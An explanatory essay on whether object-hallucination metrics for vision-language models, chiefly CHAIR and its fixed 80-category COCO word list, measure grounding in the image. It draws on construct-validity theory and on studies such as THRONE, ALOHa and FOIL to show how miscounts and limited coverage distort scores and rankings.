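# Do object-hallucination metrics with a fixed word list measure grounding in the image?

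## Object hallucination, grounding and what a valid measure would need

Object hallucination occurs when a program that describes images names an object that the image does not contain. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a caption that the program Neural Baby Talk wrote for a photograph with no bench in it: "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." Another program correctly described the same photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone. The bench is plausible because people do sit on benches while they talk on the phone, so a reader who had only the caption would have no reason to doubt it.

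The programs that make this error today are mostly vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how these models are usually built in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connecting module converts those features into a form that a large language model can process, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. Developers first train the language model on a vast body of writing to predict the next piece of text. They then train the connecting module on pairs of images and captions, and finally tune the system on examples of instructions and answers about images. This image data is far scarcer than the text used to train the language model.

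The language model therefore strongly favors some word combinations before it receives any image. After "a woman sitting on a", the word "bench" is a likely continuation with or without a photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues measured this effect in the captioning programs of 2018, which were much simpler than present models but also combined visual features with learned language patterns. They compared the programs' mistakes with the predictions of a classifier that had only the image and a language model that had only the preceding words. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork in the image. The image classifier predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model ranked "fork" first. When the researchers removed components from one captioning program step by step, the versions that hallucinated more made mistakes closer to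 the language model's predictions, and the versions that hallucinated less made mistakes closer to the image classifier's. The word "sitting" often came before a hallucinated dining table, and "kitchen" before a hallucinated sink.

Bai and colleagues also count wrong attributes (calling white blossoms pink) and wrong relations between objects as object hallucination. Metrics with a fixed list of object names check only the simplest case, whether the object is in the image.

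### What a low hallucination score can reflect

A low hallucination score can suggest that a model's description is grounded in the image, meaning that it depends on the visual evidence and would change if the relevant part of the image changed. Faithfulness is a weaker property, because a description is faithful whenever it agrees with the image, even if the model guessed. For example, most kitchens have sinks, so a model that mentions a sink whenever it describes a kitchen will usually be right.

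The score can also be low because the metric recognises few of the objects the model names. Lexical coverage is the share of those objects that the metric's word list can recognise. If a caption mentions a chandelier and the word is not on the list, the metric records neither a correct mention nor an error, so an invented chandelier does not raise the score. Coverage depends on both the word list and the text, so it can differ between two models that are equally accurate but favour different words.

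The plate of broccoli shows how weakly an answer's correctness can depend on where the answer came from. The first three cases below are invented, and the fourth is based on the caption with the missing fork.

| | The caption is right | The caption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual evidence for the object decided the word | A fork lies beside the plate and the model mentions it. Take the fork out of the photograph and the word disappears. | A spoon lies half under a napkin and the model calls it a fork. Take the spoon out and the word disappears. |
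| Visual evidence for the object did not decide the word | A fork lies beside the plate, but the model mentions it because plates of food usually come with forks. Take the fork out and the word stays. | There is no fork, and the model mentions one because plates of food usually come with forks. |

A claim about grounding concerns the rows, but a hallucination rate compares the columns. In the bottom row, the model behaves the same way in both cells, and only the photograph determines whether the result counts as an error. If nearly every plate in the test photographs had a fork beside it, this habit would rarely count as an error, and the model would appear to be grounded.

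Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, built a test around this difficulty. They paired each of 9,990 images from 17 countries of the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. In one photograph a lantern hangs in a street decorated for Ramadan; in another, a similar lantern stands among snow, baubles and evergreen branches. A model that associates lanterns with Ramadan will be right about the first photograph and may say the same of the second. Mousi and colleagues therefore credited a model with grounding on an item only if it accepted the true statement and rejected both false ones. In dialectal Arabic, a model called AIN accepted 97% of the true statements, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted at least one false statement, so it judged all three statements correctly on only about 20% of the items.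 The same logic applies to object hallucination, but the size of the gap does not carry over, because the statements in this test mostly concern what a thing or scene is, which is harder to judge than whether an object is present. Mousi and colleagues also warn that a model can achieve a low rate of accepting false statements after true ones by rejecting most statements of either kind.

A model that infers a fork from a plate has used the image, since the plate is in it, but it lacks evidence of a fork. The definition of grounding therefore needs the words "relevant part of the image". Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *VisER* that an invented object can have strong support inside a model because it fits the scene, goes with something nearby, or follows naturally from the text already written. Their detection method accordingly scores whether the image holds evidence specific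 to the object and whether the image supports the word more than the preceding text does.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when an image is ambiguous, suppressing a model's expectations can remove a useful inference from context, and that an annotator may distinguish "absent" from "not visible". For example, a reasonable person might guess that a napkin is hiding a fork. A model trained never to make such guesses could also get a low hallucination score by avoiding object words in general, and the score alone would not show whether its grounding had improved.

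### COCO and its 80 categories

The fixed list in these metrics usually comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of everyday photographs released in 2014. Annotators outlined and named the objects in each photograph, using 80 categories such as person, dog, dining table and frisbee. People also wrote captions for the same photographs.

To mark an object in a caption as hallucinated, a scorer has to know that the object is absent from the image. A list of the objects present can establish this only if the list is complete. Human captions are a poor source for such a list because, as Rohrbach and colleagues found, they frequently omit objects in the scene. If five people describe a meal and none of them mentions a fork, there may still be a fork. The COCO labels aim to be complete within 80 object categories, so a missing label can be taken to mean that the object is absent. When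 that holds, a program can score thousands of captions without anyone looking at the images again. CHAIR, the metric that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, measures the share of recognised object mentions that are hallucinated according to the reference labels, or the share of captions that contain such a mention. POPE, a later benchmark, asks a balanced set of yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image.

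A missing label shows that an object is absent only if that kind of object is on the list. COCO has no label for a chandelier, whether or not there is one in the room. Annotators can search a photograph for 80 kinds of object but not for every noun in English, so the complete labels that the scoring requires are possible only for a short list. A metric built this way is a closed-vocabulary metric. Rohrbach and colleagues said they restricted theirs to 80 objects "for easier analysis", and the restriction was fairly mild in their setting because the models they tested had learned from COCO captions and wrote sentences of about nine words. A current vision-language model can write several paragraphs about any photograph, using vocabulary it learned from other sources.

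### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced the general form of this problem because they measure traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. The standard treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which calls the trait behind a test a construct, meaning a postulated attribute that test performance is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute. The question arises whenever the attribute means more than the procedure used to measure it. For example, a clock would perfectly measure an animal's hunger if hunger were defined as the number of hours since its last meal, but it is inadequate for a researcher who means a need of the animal's tissues, because it doesn't measure how much energy the animal has spent.

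The same choice applies to hallucination rates. A researcher who defines the rate as the share of COCO objects in a caption that have no matching label needs to validate only the counting. Concluding from the rate that a model relies on the image is a claim about a construct, and that claim needs evidence.

Two of the cases in Cronbach and Meehl's paper resemble the problem with object-hallucination metrics. In a test of reasoning about data, scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. In a family of empathy tests, a judge observed a person briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so they could not show an ability to read cues from a particular person. A hallucination test has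 the same weakness if a model can pass it by using knowledge of typical scenes instead of the photograph.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of the meaning given to a score, not of the test. CHAIR can therefore be valid only for a particular purpose. It could be a good measure of how often captions mention absent COCO objects and a bad measure of grounding. Messick names two threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test is too narrow and omits important parts of what it should measure, as a list of 80 nouns does. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, is variation in scores that comes from something else. One form of it, which Messick calls irrelevant easiness, occurs when extraneous clues let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested. A kitchen is such a clue when the question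 is about a sink. Both threats can affect the same score, and their effects don't necessarily cancel out.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided validation into two steps, first stating the claims that an interpretation of the score contains and then evaluating each of them. In computing, people often skip the first step. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that researchers there tend to treat a construct as identical to its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is a model that selected patients for extra care by using the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black patients with the same needs as white patients had incurred different costs, for reasons that included unequal access to treatment, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Even accurate cost figures could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion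 about need.

AI benchmark designers have been slow to take this up. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, including models that take images, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching, the method most similar to looking up words in a list, was used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues also advise designers to check whether a phenomenon has components and to measure these separately, and there is reason to think that object hallucination has some. *DO-Bench* (2026) varied single scenes by making either the visual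 evidence easier to find or the misleading context stronger. Larger model size and better visual components often helped models recognize objects they had wrongly said were absent, but did not reliably protect them from misleading context, and model families differed widely in how well they resisted it. An average over the two abilities would not show which one a model lacks.

### Kinds of evidence

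The literature on validity divides the evidence into kinds, and each has a direct application to hallucination metrics:

- Content evidence shows that the items in a test represent the whole range of what the test should measure. A list of 80 nouns has weak content evidence if most of the objects that models invent are not on it.
- Convergent evidence is agreement between measures that approach the same property by different methods. A caption metric and a yes-or-no test converge if the models that invent few objects in captions also rarely affirm absent objects when asked.
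- Discriminant evidence shows that a score does not simply follow some other property. A hallucination rate that closely tracked the length of captions would lack it, because length is not grounding.
- Criterion evidence is agreement with an outside standard that people already trust. For object hallucination the usual standard is a group of human judges who compare each caption with its image and mark the invented objects.
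- Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the measurement in an equivalent way. If two random halves of an image set give the same model very different hallucination rates, the rate is unreliable.

Reliability is the easiest of these to obtain and the easiest to mistake for validity. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference using measurements of height. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*-th measurement is *ĥₙ = h + εₙ*, where *εₙ* is the error of that measurement. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men by more, so averaging more profiles does not remove the error. Similarly, if a hallucination metric's word list omits chandeliers, scoring ten thousand more photographs would make the score more stable but would not correct the omission.

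Convergent evidence is stronger when the two methods are more different. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, both of which affect the scores. In an early dataset they reprint, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Measures that shared a method therefore correlated far more than measures that shared a trait. Two metrics that take their answers from the same COCO labels share part of their method, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could still agree if a flaw in the labels affected both.

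Two hallucination metrics might also rank models alike because larger models tend to do better on many tests, even if neither metric measures grounding. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) applied a conventional statistical model of abilities to a large collection of benchmark results, and the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

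Criterion evidence is also limited, because human judges can assess faithfulness but not grounding. A judge with the caption and the photograph can confirm that the fork is there, but not whether the model would have written "fork" regardless of the image. Human raters could not distinguish between the two cells with a correct caption in the table above. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test it is used to check, and this applies to human judgment of grounding. Human judgment remains the best available standard for faithfulness.

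### From words to a claim about grounding

Cronbach and Meehl require a "chain of inference" between a test and its construct. For a caption metric with a fixed word list, the chain has five links, which the caption about the woman and the bench can illustrate.

1. A program picks out the words "woman", "cell phone" and "bench" and assigns them to the categories person, cell phone and bench. This fails when a caption uses a word that the list lacks, or when the program takes a hot dog for a dog.
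2. The program compares the three categories with the labels for the photograph and finds no bench. If an annotator overlooked a bench, a correct mention becomes a hallucination.
3. The verdicts become a rate, here one invented object out of three. The rate depends on what the model chose to mention as well as on how often it was wrong, and a caption that said only "a woman" would have scored perfectly.
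4. Average rates over many photographs put models in an order. That order means something only if the differences exceed chance variation and if equally grounded models can expect the same score on every kind of image, a condition called measurement invariance.
5. Someone concludes that the model at the top relies more on visual evidence than the others do. The conclusion fails if the top model guesses better from context, or if more of its inventions lie outside the list.

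An interpretation that relies on the fifth link also relies on the first four. If each link held with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all five would hold with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Real links are unlikely to be independent, and nobody knows their probabilities, but the example shows that a conclusion can be only slightly more likely than not even when each assumption behind it is reasonable.

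The links also need different fixes. A longer word list helps with the first and better annotation with the second. Neither helps with the fifth, because even a metric with a complete vocabulary and perfect labels would give the same score whether the model mentioned a fork based on the image or on learned associations. Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment that removes the fork from the image and checks whether the model still mentions it.

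## How CHAIR turns the words of a caption into a score

For each photograph, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the COCO categories that a program finds in the model's caption with a reference set, the categories that people recorded for the photograph. A category that appears only in the caption counts as hallucinated. Rohrbach and colleagues published the program and its word list, so anyone can check how it treats a particular sentence.

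### From a caption to a list of categories

The program processes a caption in five steps:

1. It tokenises the text, which means that it converts everything to lower case and splits it into words and punctuation marks.
2. It puts every word into the singular, so "dogs" becomes "dog".
3. It joins certain pairs of neighbouring words. "Hot dog" becomes a single item, which prevents the program from counting a dog.
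4. It looks up each item in a list of synonyms and discards the items that are not there.
5. It replaces each remaining item with the name of its category, so "player" becomes person and "sofa" becomes couch.

The synonym list has one line for each of the 80 categories. The line for person runs from "girl" and "boy" to "trespasser" and "villager", while the line for spoon contains only "spoon". Some lines merge things most speakers would distinguish, so a goat counts as a sheep, a bagel as a donut and a desk as a dining table.

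CHAIR also has rules for word pairs other than "hot dog". "Baby" is on the person line, so the program replaces "baby elephant" with "elephant" to avoid counting a person as well. It replaces "train track" with an item that matches no category, so that a railway line doesn't count as a train. Rohrbach and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, and the rules cover only the phrases they thought of. There is a rule for "baby bird" but none for "baby duck", so CHAIR adds a person to the list of objects when a caption mentions a baby duck.

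### The reference set

The reference set combines COCO's segmentation labels, which name the outlined objects, with the five captions that people wrote for each photograph. The program puts these captions through the same five steps as the model's caption. A category counts as present if either source contains it.

Human captions alone would omit too many objects, but the labels alone are also inadequate. Rohrbach and colleagues give the example of the category "dining table". People also call coffee tables and side tables "tables", but COCO's annotators did not label those because they are not dining tables. The synonym list maps every "table" to "dining table", so a correct mention of a coffee table would count as a hallucination unless one of the five human captions also included the word "table".

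Rohrbach and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose when they dropped either source, and they regarded the higher rates as incorrect. The rise alone doesn't show that they were wrong, because a smaller reference set can never reduce the number of mismatches. Their stronger evidence came from examples such as the tables.

CHAIR can miss hallucinations because it puts the human captions through the same steps. If one of the five people wrote "an orange cat", the reference set contains an orange, and CHAIR would not count an invented orange in the model's caption as a hallucination.

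### The two rates

CHAIR has a version for object mentions and a version for captions:

*CHAIR-i = hallucinated object mentions / all recognised object mentions*

*CHAIR-s = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions*

Lower is better for both. In the 2018 tests, Neural Baby Talk scored 5.4% on CHAIR-i and 7.4% on CHAIR-s. The "s" stands for sentence, but the program treats each caption as one unit, so one invented fork counts the same in a ten-sentence description as in a one-line caption.

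The formula for CHAIR-i leaves open how to count repeated mentions and how to combine captions. The code counts every mention, so a caption that names a bench three times contributes three mentions. It also adds up the mentions from all captions before dividing. Suppose one caption has one hallucinated mention out of two, and another has none out of eight. The code reports 1/10, whereas the average of the two captions' rates is 1/4. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for hallucinations in long descriptions, describes the usual published figure as an average over images, so papers may not all have done the same calculation.

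Counting repeated mentions can change the result greatly. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) examined 500 ordinary descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They counted each object once per image and found 1,212 real and 440 hallucinated objects, a hallucination rate of 27%. CHAIR-i, which includes repeated mentions, was 9.5% for the same descriptions. The most likely reason is that long descriptions repeatedly mention the objects that are really there.

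### A worked caption

Suppose a photograph shows a man and a sofa, and a model writes, "A man beside an orange sofa, holding a violin near a lamp." The sofa is orange, but there is no violin or lamp. The image's labels are "person" and "couch", and none of the five human-written captions mentions the sofa's colour.

| Word | Category | In the reference set? | CHAIR's verdict | In the photograph? |
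|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | person | yes | correct | yes |
| orange | orange (the fruit) | no | hallucinated | as a colour |
| sofa | couch | yes | correct | yes |
| violin | none | | not counted | no |
| lamp | none | | not counted | no |

CHAIR-i is 1/3, the same as for the caption with the invented bench. Here, however, the one error CHAIR recorded is a false positive, and the model invented two of the four objects it named. CHAIR-s correctly classes the caption as hallucinated, but for the wrong reason.

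If the sofa had been red and the model had said so, the caption would have scored a perfect 0 out of 2, even though it still mentioned the violin and the lamp. The false alarm about the fruit happened to bring the score closer to the true share of one half. The two kinds of error therefore need separate treatment. Metrics without a fixed list, such as the one by Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), widen the vocabulary, which addresses only the missed violin and lamp.

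### Words that match without naming an object in the scene

The program does not identify parts of speech, so it counts "orange" as a fruit wherever the word occurs. Step 2 can also turn a verb into an object, so "the road forks" yields a fork. Wang and Lai report that the official script also counts "seated" as a chair and "tied" as a tie. The 2018 program would not do this, since it only puts words into the singular, and "seated" is not on its list. Wang and Lai describe a script that tags each word's part of speech and reduces the word to its dictionary form, and they take a recall figure from its output. The 2018 code does none of this, so they evidently used a later version under the same name. The original runs on Python 2, a retired version of the language, so later users had a reason to rewrite it.

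A noun can also match the word list while referring to something else. Wang and Lai found that CHAIR counted a "vessel sink", a basin that stands on a counter, as a boat because "vessel" is listed as a synonym for "boat". The 2018 code does not count "toilet seat" as a chair, as Wang and Lai point out, although Kaul and colleagues give it as another example of this error. The program replaces "toilet seat" with "toilet", and if "toilet" occurs anywhere in a caption, it also deletes every remaining "seat". The second rule is meant for phrases like "the seat of the toilet", but it would also make CHAIR miss an invented window seat in a caption that mentions a toilet.

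Negation causes a different problem, because the word does refer to the right kind of object. "There is no dog in the yard" contains "dog", and the program has no rule for "no". If the image shows no dog, CHAIR counts "dog" as a hallucination even though the sentence is true.

Current models also write about things that might be there. Kaul and colleagues show a description of a fruit shop that calls the displays appealing "for customers" and inviting "for shoppers". Neither phrase means that anyone is in the picture, but CHAIR counts a hallucinated person. Kaul and colleagues attribute the error to both words, although only "shopper" is on the 2018 list, so a model that wrote "customers" both times would have avoided it. The short captions of 2018 had little room for such remarks.

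### How many hallucinations are matching errors

Wang and Lai removed three types of miscount from the official results: "orange" as a colour, verb forms such as "seated", and objects mentioned in negations. They call the remaining cases *reachable* hallucinations, because their method acts only on words that its own text rules classify as object mentions. The table gives their counts for 500 COCO images. LLaVA-1.5-7B is an open model from 2023, and the others are more recent.

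| Model | Official count | Colour "orange" | Not a noun | Negation | Other | Reachable count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 422 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 26 | 24 | 1 | 0 | 163 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 80 | 44 | 2 | 1 | 313 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 83 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 351 |

The rules removed 2% of the hallucinations counted for LLaVA and between 24% and 29% of those counted for the three Qwen models, which write longer descriptions and more often mention colours and postures, as in "orange cat" or "seated person". This difference is enough to reverse the ranking of Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The official CHAIR-s finds hallucinations in 57.8% of Qwen's captions and 50.0% of LLaVA's. After the correction, the figures are 46.0% for Qwen and 49.4% for LLaVA.

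Matching errors also limit how far better grounding can lower the count. When Wang and Lai applied their method at its strictest setting to Qwen3-VL-8B, the official count fell from 440 to 137, but 123 of the remaining cases were miscounts.

They stood to benefit from the smaller count because it makes their method look more effective. CHAIR-s fell by 58% on the official count and by 94% on the reachable one. But their check of the removals is reassuring. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read 232 removed items twice. In 221 the word did not refer to the object, 7 were negations, and the other 4 all came from one image with the ambiguous phrase "orange fruit".

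The three rules also leave many errors in place. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the photographs for the 313 reachable hallucinations of Qwen3-VL-8B, again in two passes. In 114 cases the word did not refer to the category at all, as with the vessel sink. Together with the 127 cases that the rules had already removed, that makes 241 misread words among 440 official hallucinations, or 55%. Both passes judged the object absent in only 58 cases, and at least one pass did so in 99. Most of the rest concern the labels, not the wording. These numbers come from one model's captions, and the AI judge is an imperfect standard, since its two passes agreed on only 82% of the items. But even if the object was absent in all 99 cases, fewer than a quarter of the official hallucinations were clearly invented objects.

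### A language model as the reader

Kaul and colleagues replaced the string matching with language models that read the whole description. The model under test first describes each of 5,000 COCO photographs in detail. A separate language model then receives the description, without the photograph, and answers a yes-or-no question about each of the 80 categories, such as whether the text implies that a person is in the image. A "yes" for a category that the photograph lacks counts as a hallucination. Because the second model uses the context of each word, it can answer "no" for the person category when the only mention of people is that a shop is inviting to shoppers.

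A single language model is not reliable enough for this. Kaul and colleagues found that two sizes of FLAN-T5 could give opposite answers to the same question about the same text, and that one model could change its answer when the question was reworded. They therefore use three sizes of FLAN-T5 and three wordings, and keep an answer only if all nine combinations agree. For most of the models they evaluated, this rule discarded between 2.4% and 3.6% of the answers. The loss matters more than these percentages suggest, because most of the 80 questions about each description are trivial and the discarded answers probably concern the sentences that are hardest to interpret. With 400,000 questions in total, 2.4% is 9,600 answers, or nearly two per description. The exact threshold matters little for comparing models, since a simple majority of the nine answers ranked them almost identically, with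 rank correlations above 0.94.

A human judge compared CHAIR with THRONE by checking 165 descriptions, 15 from each of 11 models. The two methods had agreed on about 70% of all descriptions, and in that group the judge found errors in 2.5% of the object judgements. Where they disagreed, CHAIR was wrong in 23.3% of its judgements and THRONE in 8.0%. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall error rate of 8.8% for CHAIR and about 4% for THRONE. Kaul and colleagues summarise this as a precision of 91% for CHAIR and 96% for THRONE in judging hallucinations.

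The calculation does not show that 91% of the hallucinations CHAIR flags are real, although that summary suggests it does. The judge assessed about three or four objects per description, so the judgements seem to include the many objects that were correctly mentioned. If CHAIR flagged a quarter of all mentions and every wrong judgement was a false alarm, an overall error rate of 8.8% would mean that about 35% of the flags were wrong. This reading makes the result easier to reconcile with the much higher share of misread words that Wang and Lai found, although they studied a newer model with longer captions. It does not affect the conclusion that the language-model reader makes about half as many mistakes.

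THRONE's mistakes come mostly from COCO's definitions. The category "tv" includes computer monitors, but a language model that reads about a monitor will usually say that there is no television. CHAIR avoids this mistake because its hand-made list includes "monitor" under "tv". The language model also answers only the questions it receives. For the caption with the orange sofa, it would ideally reject the fruit and accept the man and the sofa. It would not be asked about the violin, so the score would be 0 hallucinations out of 2 objects.

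### What string matching still offers

CHAIR needs one pass through a caption and a word list, which any computer can do in moments. THRONE's nine combinations have to answer 3.6 million questions for each model under test. Kaul and colleagues chose readers small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but THRONE still takes much more computation than CHAIR, which matters to a developer who wants a score after every change to a model.

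String matching is also repeatable. Wang and Lai rescored a set of LLaVA captions that other researchers had released and got exactly the published values, 50.0% for CHAIR-s and 15.4% for CHAIR-i. When they had the same model caption the same images again with newer software, only 20 of 500 captions were word for word the same and CHAIR-i was 13.9%, so the scoring was more stable than the captions. Getting the same score does require the same word list and, as the case of "seated" shows, the same version of the script.

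The fixed word list limits CHAIR's use outside COCO. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) used CHAIR to label training examples for a program that detects hallucinated words. To apply CHAIR to BDD100K, a dataset of street scenes, they had to write new synonyms for the dataset's ten categories. Their list has "van" under truck, whereas the COCO list has it under car. They also included "ride" as a synonym for car, so CHAIR could wrongly count a car in a sentence about people who ride bicycles.

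Fieback and colleagues acknowledged that CHAIR misinterprets some text. They chose it anyway because it is automatic and reproducible and classifies each word individually. Several alternatives use a language model to split a caption into claims, which introduces errors of its own and doesn't identify which word is wrong.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same feature as a benefit for explaining "what the model invents and when". Strictly, CHAIR shows which word failed to match, which in the orange sofa caption is "orange". But its mistakes are easy to find because, for every hallucination, the program saves the word in the caption, its position and the category it matched. Wang and Lai discovered the problem with the colour orange by grouping the flagged items by category and wording. THRONE's readers return only a yes or a no for each category, so a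 researcher who doubts a verdict has to search the description for the sentence that caused it.

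## Invented objects that the word list cannot see

The caption about the orange sofa included an invented violin and lamp, and CHAIR counted neither as a hallucination. How much such omissions distort a model's score depends on how often the model names unlisted objects and how often it is wrong about them.

### Splitting the error rate in two

Suppose that a model names *N* objects across a set of photographs. The list contains *n* of them, and the model invented *k* of those. It also invented *m* of the *N − n* objects that the list lacks. Rohrbach and colleagues write the denominator of CHAIR-i as "all objects mentioned", but their program discards unlisted words before it counts anything. Even with perfect word matching and perfect labels, it would therefore calculate *k/n*, while the share of all named objects that the model invented is *(k + m)/N*. The two are connected by a weighted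 average:

*R = cL + (1 − c)U*

Here *R = (k + m)/N* is the true rate, *L = k/n* is the rate among listed objects, *U = m/(N − n)* is the rate among unlisted objects, and the weight *c = n/N* is lexical coverage. CHAIR-i estimates *L* and gives no information about *U* or *c*. Subtracting *L* from both sides gives the size of the distortion:

*R − L = (1 − c)(U − L)*

The distortion disappears if the list covers everything the model names, or if the model is wrong equally often about listed and unlisted objects. If the model is wrong more often about unlisted objects, CHAIR-i is too low, and the distortion grows with the model's vocabulary.

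This can reverse a ranking. In the invented example below, each model names 100 objects, and model B uses rarer words.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed objects named | 90 | 50 |
| Invented among them | 9 | 4 |
| Unlisted objects named | 10 | 50 |
| Invented among them | 3 | 15 |
| CHAIR-i | 10% | 8% |
| True rate | 12% | 19% |

CHAIR-i ranks model B above model A, although model B's captions contain more invented objects. Both models invent 30% of the objects they name that are not on the word list, but such unlisted objects make up half of all the objects model B names and only a tenth of those model A names.

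Even the true rate depends on which kinds of object a model mentions as well as on its skill. Model B does better than model A on listed objects and equally well on unlisted ones. Its total is worse only because it mentions more unlisted objects, which are harder to get right. *R* is the right figure for how often a caption will mislead a reader, but a developer comparing the models' ability to recognise objects should look at *L* and *U* separately.

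If *U* is unknown, *R* can lie anywhere from *cL*, when every unlisted object is real, to *cL + (1 − c)*, when none is. The range is 9% to 19% for model A and 4% to 54% for model B. If researchers published lexical coverage next to CHAIR-i, readers could at least see how wide this range is.

Real models differ in how many of their invented objects are on the list. Wang and Lai had a judge check every noun in captions of 100 images from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with its own fixed list of objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented 57 listed and 18 unlisted objects, and Qwen3-VL-8B invented 38 listed and 47 unlisted ones. LLaVA invented more of the listed objects, but Qwen invented more in total, 85 against 75. Qwen still had the lower overall rate, 6.3% against 13.4%, because it named more than twice as many objects, so the ranking by rate did not change.

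### How much a list covers

In *OVFact*, Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) marked the objects in 100 human-written descriptions from each of two datasets and checked how many CHAIR could find by matching strings against its word list. It found 28% in Localized Narratives and only 2% in DOCCI, whose descriptions are much longer and more detailed. A language model found 97% in both.

The 2% figure is doubtful because the share rose to 79% when Wysoczańska and colleagues added part-of-speech tagging to the string matching. Tagging can't add words to a list, so either the plain version missed words on the list or the tagged version accepted words that aren't on it. The 28% figure is less extreme, but even at that rate CHAIR would ignore most of the objects in an ordinary long description.

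CHAIR can also miss an error in a listed word if the word's category is too broad. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, show a photograph of a goose that a captioning program called a duck. CHAIR records no error because both words count as "bird". *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which still uses CHAIR to label hallucinations, gives the example of a caption that places one person on the left and another on the right when the image shows only one person. CHAIR cannot detect the invented second person because "person" is in the reference set.

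### ALOHa

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced the list with two language tools, one that finds the objects in a caption and one that compares them with a reference. Their metric has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists the visible objects in the caption together with their adjectives, and does the same for captions that people wrote. An object detector adds the COCO objects it finds in the photograph to the reference. The language model also marks doubtful objects, so "there may be a Frisbee" produces "Frisbee (possibly)", which ALOHa does not penalise.
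2. A smaller model, S-BERT, turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
3. An algorithm called the Hungarian method pairs the caption's objects with reference objects, using each object at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. An object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the caption's score is the lowest score of any object in it.

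ALOHa gives graded scores, so it penalizes "wolf" less than "potato" when the photograph shows a dog. It also adds the plain noun to the reference for every described object, so if the reference mentions a white shirt, "shirt" in a caption matches perfectly but "purple shirt" does not.

To test ALOHa, Petryk and colleagues created HAT, a set of 490 machine-written captions of COCO photographs. Trained experts marked every word that the image did not support, after crd workers' labels had proved not good enough. The main measure was localisation accuracy, the share of incorrect captions for which a metric flagged something that was actually wrong. On the 400 test captions, CHAIR scored 6.7% and ALOHa 20.3%. CHAIR did badly even though the photographs came from COCO and the scoring rule favoured it. CHAIR needed only one correct flag among several, while ALOHa's lowest-scoring object had to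 be a wrong one.

Both figures are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs, numbers and relations, which neither metric can locate. The difference between the metrics also comes from a small number of captions. About 135 of the 400 captions contained an error, judging by the score of a baseline that treats every caption alike, so CHAIR located the error in roughly 9 captions and ALOHa in roughly 27.

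### FOIL and nocaps-FOIL

Two larger tests show how much a comparison between metrics depends on which words are wrong. In FOIL, a 2017 dataset, each false caption is a correct caption of a COCO photograph with one object word replaced, such as "bus" with "car". Petryk and colleagues built a counterpart, nocaps-FOIL, from photographs and captions with a wider range of objects. Its replacement words come from the 600 classes of Open Images, a larger dataset.

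| Localisation accuracy | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% |

FOIL suits CHAIR almost perfectly. The dataset replaces words that match COCO categories with other COCO words, chosen by hand to be related but visually distinct. Every invented object is therefore on the list and belongs to a different category from the object it replaced. All the errors fall under *L* in the formula, so a high score on FOIL does not measure *U*.

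The breakdown of nocaps-FOIL supports this explanation. CHAIR's accuracy was only 13.5% on photographs whose objects all belong to the COCO set, about the same as the 12.2% on photographs of objects outside it. The most likely reason is that most of the replacement words were still not on the list. A developer who tests on COCO images therefore cannot assume that the list covers a model's mistakes.

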